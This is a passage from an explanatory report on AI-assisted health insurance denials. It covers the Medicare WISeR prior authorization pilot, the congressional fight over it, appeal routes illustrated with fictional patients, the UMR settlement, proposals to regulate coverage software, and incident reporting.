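The six states got prior authorization, AI and savings-based pay at the same time, so comparing them with other states shows only the combined effect. CMS could help isolate the effect of pay by giving three of the companies a flat fee per review and comparing their denial rates with the others'. It could also test the software's influence by hiding its recommendations from randomly chosen clinicians, as UnitedHealth could do with nH Predict.

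### CMS's case for the pilot

CMS emphasizes that the pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers. A request that met the criteria in 2025 still meets them, and doctors send largely the same records, but earlier. Prior authorization can also protect patients from procedures that won't help them and spare hospitals unexpected unpaid bills.

CMS expects technology to make prior authorization less burdensome. *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (Federal Register, 2025) reports that some Medicare Advantage insurers were approving requests almost instantly when the coverage criteria were very clear. It also cites an evaluation of an earlier program for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips as evidence that refusals had not led to more deaths. That program is only a rough guide to WISeR because its contractors had no share in the savings.

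Skin substitutes are the best example of the spending that worries CMS. Medicare spent $510 million on them in 2019 and $10.3 billion in 2024, and federal investigators found several cases of fraud. The pilot is a poor remedy, though, because most of the increase came from higher prices, which prior authorization doesn't control. A separate national rule cut the price in January 2026, and CMS expects it to reduce this spending by nearly 90 percent.

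Without skin substitutes, the potential savings are modest. Medicare spent about $2 billion on the pilot's other treatments in 2024, and about a fifth of the patients lived in the pilot states. If those states also accounted for a fifth of the spending, their share was roughly $400 million a year. A 20 percent fall in use would save about $80 million, before subtracting what CMS pays the companies and what hospitals pay staff to handle the requests. Medicare keeps all the savings when a doctor stops requesting a treatment, because the companies earn money only from requests and bills they refuse.

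CMS has considered expanding the pilot to cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, according to a June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained. Three days is a long time to wait for some of that care, and a contractor would earn far more by wrongly denying an expensive cancer drug than by refusing an injection.

### The GAO finding and the fight in Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) says the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from Medicare's regular contractors to the companies, and that their technology and pay could affect which claims Medicare approves. The health department replied that its notice was only guidance and that the pilot was voluntary.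 GAO answered that doctors in the six states can't avoid the pilot, even if it may be voluntary for the companies.

GAO's decision let Democrats force a vote on repeal that opponents couldn't filibuster. On July 16 the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up the repeal. The decision didn't stop the pilot, and GAO did not find that the companies had wrongly refused care.

Opposition in the House has been less partisan. In June the Republican-led Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar the government from funding WISeR or similar programs in traditional Medicare. The committee had adopted a similar ban in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. This year's bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the pilot running.

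The stopgap expires on December 11, 2026. Hanson reported in November that opponents could try to add a ban to the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, and a House Democratic task force has recommended ending the pilot. But President Trump could veto a ban. If Congress passes another extension without a ban, the companies will keep reviewing requests.

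## How a wrong decision gets escalated and corrected

Unlike Frank under WISeR, most people with private insurance can formally appeal before treatment, and patients already receiving care have a faster route. These routes correct many wrong denials, but only if a patient, relative or doctor uses them in time.

### From a phone call to an outside reviewer

Ruth's son Paul, also fictional, is 52 and works for a warehouse company that pays its employees' medical claims itself. He has injured his spine, and the company's claims administrator refuses to approve inpatient rehabilitation.

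The quickest remedy is a peer-to-peer review, in which Paul's doctor calls the administrator's doctor. Paul's doctor can point to a therapist's note that a summary left out, and the other doctor may approve the care during the call. Federal rules for employer plans don't require this call or set a deadline for it. The call usually doesn't count as an appeal, so Paul's time to appeal keeps running while his doctor waits for a call back.

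| Step | Time to file | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | | 15 days before treatment, 30 days after it, 72 hours if urgent |
| Internal appeal | 180 days | 30 days before treatment, 60 days after it |
| Expedited internal appeal | 180 days | 72 hours |
| Independent external review | Four months | 45 days, or 72 hours if urgent |

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995* gives the time limits for first decisions. *Group Health Plan Claims and Appeals* (2024), a report by the ERISA Advisory Council, which advises the department, gives those for internal decisions. Paul could wait 90 days for the three decisions, or nine days if his case is urgent. In an urgent case, he can also ask for the internal and external reviews at the same time.

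Paul's case is urgent if a physician who knows his condition believes that waiting would endanger Paul's life or health, or leave him in severe pain. The plan is supposed to defer to that physician, but the ERISA Advisory Council heard that some insurers and administrators refuse to. Under a similar Medicare Advantage rule, an insurer must speed up its decision if a physician indicates that the standard wait could seriously harm the patient, according to the 2022 chart *Medicare Advantage Determinations and Appeals*.

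External review is the strongest of these routes because the reviewer works for neither the plan nor its administrator, and the plan has to follow the reviewer's decision. It applies to disputes about medical judgment, so if Paul's plan excludes inpatient rehabilitation altogether, an external reviewer generally can't make the plan cover it.

### When coverage of a nursing stay is ending

Ruth has much less time. Suppose she receives her Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage on Wednesday, and it gives Friday as the day coverage ends. Her fast appeal would go like this:

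1. By noon on Thursday, Ruth or someone acting for her contacts the independent reviewer named on the notice, a Quality Improvement Organization under contract with Medicare.
2. By the end of Thursday, the insurer sends her a detailed explanation and gives the reviewer its records.
3. The reviewer asks Ruth why she thinks her care should continue.
4. The reviewer decides by close of business on the day after it has the information it needs, which would probably be Friday.

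Under the federal rule reproduced by FindLaw, the insurer has to prove that ending coverage is correct. That helps Ruth, because a prediction of 16 days doesn't prove that she can now get to the bathroom alone. The detailed explanation must cite the Medicare rule and the facts about her that the insurer relied on. But according to CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC*, only patients who appeal receive it, so Ruth must decide whether to appeal before she sees the full reasons.

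The insurer pays until the date on the notice. After that, the facility can't bill Ruth until the reviewer decides, according to Medicare Interactive. Coverage continues if she wins, but if she loses, she may owe for every day she stayed after the end date. At a hypothetical $400 a day, delaying the decision from Friday to Monday could cost her about $800 for the weekend.

There are two main exceptions. If the insurer delays the decision by sending its records late, it pays for the extra days. If Ruth hasn't received a valid notice, coverage continues for at least two days after she gets one.

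Hospital patients have better financial protection. Medicare's *Fast appeals* page says that a patient who appeals a hospital discharge on time doesn't owe the hospital's charges incurred through noon on the day after the decision, apart from the usual cost sharing. Ruth's financial risk is greater, even though she may be just as unsafe at home.

Patients often don't appeal because they couldn't afford the stay if they lost, according to LeadingAge, which represents nonprofit providers of care for older people. Until recently, Medicare Advantage patients who left the facility for that reason also lost the right to a fast appeal. A 2024 CMS rule ended this and required the independent reviewer to accept late requests, according to the American Hospital Association (2024). Medicare's web page still directs patients who miss the deadline to their plan, so they could end up asking the insurer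 to review its own decision.

If Ruth loses, she has 60 days to ask the reviewer to reconsider, and the reviewer has 14 days to answer. After that, she can ask for a hearing before a judge. If she wins, the insurer can still end coverage later, but it must give her a new notice, and she can appeal again. Someone may have to appeal by phone several times during one recovery.

### Why so few patients appeal

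In a 2023 KFF survey of 3,605 insured adults, 18 percent said they'd had a claim denied in the past year. Of those, 84 percent took some action, but only about 15 percent filed a formal appeal, according to the ERISA Advisory Council. More than half of the people surveyed weren't sure they had a right to appeal.

The U.S. Department of Labor gives a far lower appeal rate for employer plans. It estimates about 271 million denied health claims a year and 474,000 appeals, or about one appeal for every 570 denials. The department made these estimates to calculate paperwork costs, and they are not counts of real cases. The two rates also measure different things, since one person can have many denied claims in a year, including claims denied over billing errors that cost the patient nothing.

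Employers and claims administrators told the council that many denials result from a wrong code or a missing form, and that a phone call fixes them without an appeal. One group of plans suggested that a low appeal rate could be a sign that claims processing works well.

That may explain many small claims, but patient advocates described obstacles that matter more when someone needs treatment. They told the council that getting documents from a plan often takes longer than researching and writing the appeal. The American Medical Association said some physicians have become too discouraged to appeal even strong cases. It reported that after a denial, 24 percent of patients didn't get the recommended care and 26 percent delayed it.

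One witness proposed making appeals automatic. In Medicare Advantage, only the second appeal is automatic, so someone still has to file the first. Reviewing every denial would be expensive. The Labor Department estimates that employer plans refuse 8.1 million requests a year before treatment. At the $223 an hour it assumes for a doctor, a one-hour review of each would cost about $1.8 billion a year. Automatic review makes more sense for a smaller group, such as patients about to lose care they are already receiving.

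### What a patient needs to see

To contest a denial that software helped produce, Paul needs to know which criterion he failed, which facts the reviewer relied on, who the reviewer was and what the software did. Federal rules for employer plans give him most of this, though often only if he asks.

| What Paul needs | What he can get now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion | The notice must cite the plan provision. He can get any internal guideline free on request. | The guideline itself may not come with the notice. |
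| The facts | The notice must give specific reasons and list any missing information. He can request all records relevant to his claim. | The records may arrive too late to help. |
| The reviewer | The plan must identify the medical experts it consulted, even if it didn't follow their advice. | He may not learn how long they spent or what they read. |
| The tool's role | No federal rule expressly requires the notice to mention AI. | He may not know that a program summarized his record or recommended denial. |

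The last gap matters most for AI. The detailed explanation in Ruth's fast appeal doesn't have to mention software either, and state disclosure rules generally don't cover individual cases.

The ERISA Advisory Council recommended in 2024 that the Labor Department require plans to disclose whether they used AI to decide a claim. Charlotte Tschider, a law professor who advised the council, wanted plans to also disclose the inputs that weighed heavily in a denial. Her version would be more useful, because patients would learn to ignore a sentence about AI if most notices carried the same one. From a list of inputs, Paul could see that the program had no therapy notes from the past week.

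Paul may already be able to get some of this information. His right to relevant records covers material the plan generated while making its decision, and he can argue that this material includes an AI summary or prediction. He should ask for those by name. Comparing the summary with his full record may be the easiest way to find the missing note.

Notices could also arrive faster. In July 2026 the Labor Department proposed making it easier for employer plans to send required notices electronically (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Labor Department proposes rule expanding disclosure e-delivery for employer plans*). Electronic delivery would save days in an urgent case, but a patient in a rehabilitation bed may not be checking email. One member of the advisory council opposed making it the default, partly because people are more likely to overlook electronic notices.

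### Workers outside state law

ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employer benefit plans. It exempts state insurance laws, but it doesn't let a state treat a self-funded plan as an insurer, so state laws on AI denials probably don't protect Paul. Many workers don't know their plan is self-funded, because their insurance card may carry the name of an insurer that only processes the claims.

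CMS's 2024 rule on faster decisions and clearer notices doesn't fill the gap because, as The Regulatory Review points out, it doesn't cover most employer plans. Paul's plan can take 15 days to decide a request that Ruth's insurer would have to decide within seven.

Paul instead has the right to a "full and fair review". The person who decides his appeal can't be the one who denied the claim. If the case depends on medical judgment, the plan must consult a health professional with suitable training who wasn't involved in the first decision. The plan must also consider everything Paul submits, and it can't hire, pay or promote reviewers based on how likely they are to support denials.

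The requirement to consult a suitable professional applies only to appeals. The council heard of a foot surgeon judging a request for spinal surgery and recommended requiring relevant expertise for first decisions too.

AI could undermine the rule requiring a new reviewer. If the second doctor reads the same AI summary as the first, they may make the same mistake in Paul's case. According to KFF, the Labor Department has issued no guidance on AI in these reviews. The department could require the appeal reviewer to start from the original records.

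Paul can sue if his appeals fail, or earlier if the plan breaks the rules on handling claims. But a court can generally order the plan to pay only the benefits it owed, and sometimes legal fees. It can't compensate him for lost wages if the delay leaves him unable to work. If he never had the rehabilitation because he couldn't pay for it, there may be no bill for the plan to reimburse. The judge will usually consider only the evidence in the claim file, so Paul needs to submit his best evidence during the appeal.

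Karen Handorf, a lawyer who represents patients, told the council that patients can't recover legal fees for the appeal itself, which makes it hard to find a lawyer for a small claim. She wanted patients to be able to recover damages when a wrongful denial harms their health. Insurers answered that the risk to their reputation already gives them a reason to decide claims fairly.

### The UMR settlement

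Government enforcement can help patients who would never sue, but it is slow. In July 2023 the Labor Department sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles claims for self-funded plans. The department's *US Department of Labor sues Wisconsin-based third-party claims administrator* describes denials dating back to 2015 in at least 2,136 plans.

The department alleged that UMR judged emergency room claims by diagnosis code alone, although the legal test is whether a sensible person without medical training would have thought it was an emergency. A patient with chest pain could lose coverage because the pain turned out to be heartburn. The department also alleged that UMR denied nearly all claims for urine drug screening without checking medical necessity. The complaint, quoted in the Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*, said UMR "applied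 no standard and simply denied all the claims".

The suit alleges that UMR changed its drug screening policy in 2018 only after finding that 98 percent of its denials of emergency room claims had been overturned on appeal, according to Healthcare Dive. Even after the change, UMR allegedly kept denying claims from settings other than emergency rooms and urgent care centers.

The two sides settled in February 2025 for at least $20.25 million. Their proposed *Consent Order and Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 2025) gives patients $68.85 for each drug screening claim. Patients can get up to $103.27 more if they prove within 165 days that they paid more themselves, which could require a receipt from 2015. UMR also agreed to reprocess emergency room claims for its current clients. It said it had stopped both practices, and it admitted no wrongdoing.

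Most of the money comes from the plans UMR works for, because the order lets UMR charge the payments to them. This is partly reasonable, since those plans would have paid the claims if UMR had approved them. But UMR, which is accused of making the wrong decisions, pays only the administrative costs and a penalty equal to 10 percent of the drug screening payments. If the payments came to the $20.25 million minimum, the penalty would be at most about $2 million.

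The U.S. Department of Labor's *Acting Secretary of Labor's Memorandum of Law* (2025) defends the settlement as fair and reasonable and notes the benefit of avoiding long litigation. An AI tool could produce the same pattern of denials. An administrator that tracked reversals by claim type and had to suspend a rule when most appeals against it succeeded would have caught this problem years earlier. Scott and DeSaulnier, two House Democrats, have since urged the department to act on wrongful denials by employer plans.

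### Oliva's plan to regulate the software

Jennifer Oliva, who earlier argued that the FDA should review coverage algorithms, now proposes that states regulate coverage software as a product, much as the FDA regulates medical devices. Monahan (2026) summarizes the plan in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*. A new state office staffed by data scientists, health researchers and civil rights lawyers would have to validate each tool before use and would monitor it afterward. Patients would get enough information to support an appeal and could sue over violations.

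The duties would fall on software vendors, not health plans. Oliva argues that this could avoid ERISA, because states already regulate pharmacies and other businesses that serve employer plans. If she is right, the same validated tool would be used for both Ann and Paul.

The Supreme Court has given Oliva's side some support. In 2020 it upheld an Arkansas law on what drug benefit managers pay pharmacies, even though the law could raise costs for self-funded plans. But in 2016 it stopped Vermont from making such plans report their claims data, because reporting and record-keeping are central to running a plan. Under these decisions, Oliva's testing requirement looks less likely to be overridden by ERISA than her requirement to explain decisions to patients, since ERISA already governs what a denial notice must contain. A law aimed only at coverage software is also harder to present as general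 product regulation than a pharmacy law is.

An insurer may also own the company that makes its software, as UnitedHealth does with nH Predict. If a state regulated only software that one company sells to another, insurers could avoid the law by building their own. A law that also covered tools built in-house would look more like regulation of how plans decide claims.

Oliva admits that courts could reject her reading of ERISA. She argues that the law would still cover everyone except people in self-funded plans, including Medicare Advantage patients. That claim is doubtful, because Oliva herself wrote in 2025 that states generally can't regulate Medicare, and federal Medicare law defeated most of the claims in the Lokken case. The proposal might therefore protect neither Paul nor Ruth.

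It is also especially vulnerable to federal efforts against state AI laws because it regulates developers directly. The House draft that would block state laws on AI development could invalidate most of it.

Oliva answers the objection that testing would discourage innovation by arguing that discouraging an unsound tool is a success. That is right, but the cost of testing would also discourage some sound tools from small companies. States could reduce this cost by accepting each other's validation. The plan is worth trying for Ann and others with state-regulated insurance, but action by Congress or the Labor Department would protect Paul more reliably.

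### Reporting a suspected AI error in care

Suppose Ruth's ECG program reports that her heart is normal, but an ultrasound later shows that it is weak. After treating her, the staff should save the trace, the program's output and the software version, because an update could make the error impossible to reproduce. They then file a report in the hospital's incident system, and the hospital's safety team decides whether the error must also be reported outside the hospital.

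| What happened | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|
| The missed reading may have contributed to Ruth's death. | Report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. |
| It may have contributed to a serious injury. | Report it to the manufacturer within 10 working days. |
| A doctor caught the mistake in time. | Nothing under FDA rules, though it can report voluntarily. |
| The software isn't a medical device. | Nothing under FDA device rules, even if the patient died. |

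A manufacturer that learns of a death or serious injury generally has 30 days to tell the FDA. Doctors' offices don't have to report, but they can do so through MedWatch, the FDA's reporting system. Hospitals can also share reports confidentially with patient safety organizations, which look for patterns across their members. Confidentiality encourages staff to be frank, but it means that other hospitals and the public may not hear about a faulty program.

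These systems work best when a device visibly breaks. An AI program can fail while appearing to work normally, and staff may blame a colleague's judgment without knowing that software influenced it.

Gradual decline is even harder to see. Suppose 50 hospitals each use the ECG program every year on 10 patients with weak hearts, and an update raises its miss rate from 10 to 20 percent. Each hospital would see about two misses a year instead of one, which looks like chance. Together they would see 100 instead of 50. Individual reports won't reveal this unless hospitals also share how many patients they tested and which version they used.

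Coverage algorithms have no equivalent system. If Ruth falls after her insurer stops paying, she can appeal or complain to Medicare, but the insurer has no general duty to report the fall as a possible software failure. The hospital that treats her second fracture may not know that a model predicted her length of stay. A useful reporting system would let the hospital report the case to CMS and require the insurer to explain what part its software played.

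### When software should hand over a case

Appeals and incident reports come after a mistake. Insurers could prevent some of the harm by programming their tools to send certain cases to a person before anyone denies or ends care. Existing rules support parts of the design described below, but no federal rule requires all of it.

| Trigger | What the software looks for | What happens before any denial |
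|---|---|---|
| Urgent need | The treating doctor marks the request urgent, or the patient is waiting in a hospital bed. | A clinician reviews it within hours. |
| Missing records | There are no recent therapy notes, or a fax is unreadable. | Someone calls the facility. The software doesn't treat a missing note as evidence against the patient. |
| Rare condition | The tool's data include few similar patients. | A specialist reviews the full record without seeing the prediction. |
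| Disagreement with the treating doctor | The tool recommends less care than the doctor ordered. | The reviewer offers the doctor a call. |
| Risk of interrupted care | The patient is partway through treatment. | The insurer keeps paying until the reviewer and any fast appeal have reached a decision. |

The trigger for rare conditions addresses a concern that Steve Butterfield of the Leukemia & Lymphoma Society raised with the ERISA Advisory Council. People with blood cancers often need treatment that is unusual for their age group, so a model that compares them with typical patients may classify necessary care as excessive.

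Disagreement with the doctor is the broadest trigger, because nearly every medical denial overrides a doctor's request. An insurer that finds it too expensive to make a call before every denial could start with cases where the doctor's notes directly contradict the tool's reason, as the note from Ann's therapist did.

The other four triggers could also flag many cases. If each applied to 10 percent of requests, independently of the others, about 34 percent of requests would set off at least one. But approvals do not need to be held up. In the earlier example, software left 224 of 1,000 requests for people. If the same 34 percent applied to those, about 77 would need the fuller review.

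Employer plans already have a version of the last trigger, since they must continue an ongoing course of treatment during an appeal. If a patient asks to extend urgent care beyond what the plan approved, the plan has 24 hours to answer. Medicare could give nursing facility patients similar protection by making the insurer pay until the independent reviewer decides. Some patients would appeal just to gain a few days, but decisions are due so quickly that the cost per patient would be small. At $400 a day, three extra days for Ruth would cost her insurer $1,200.
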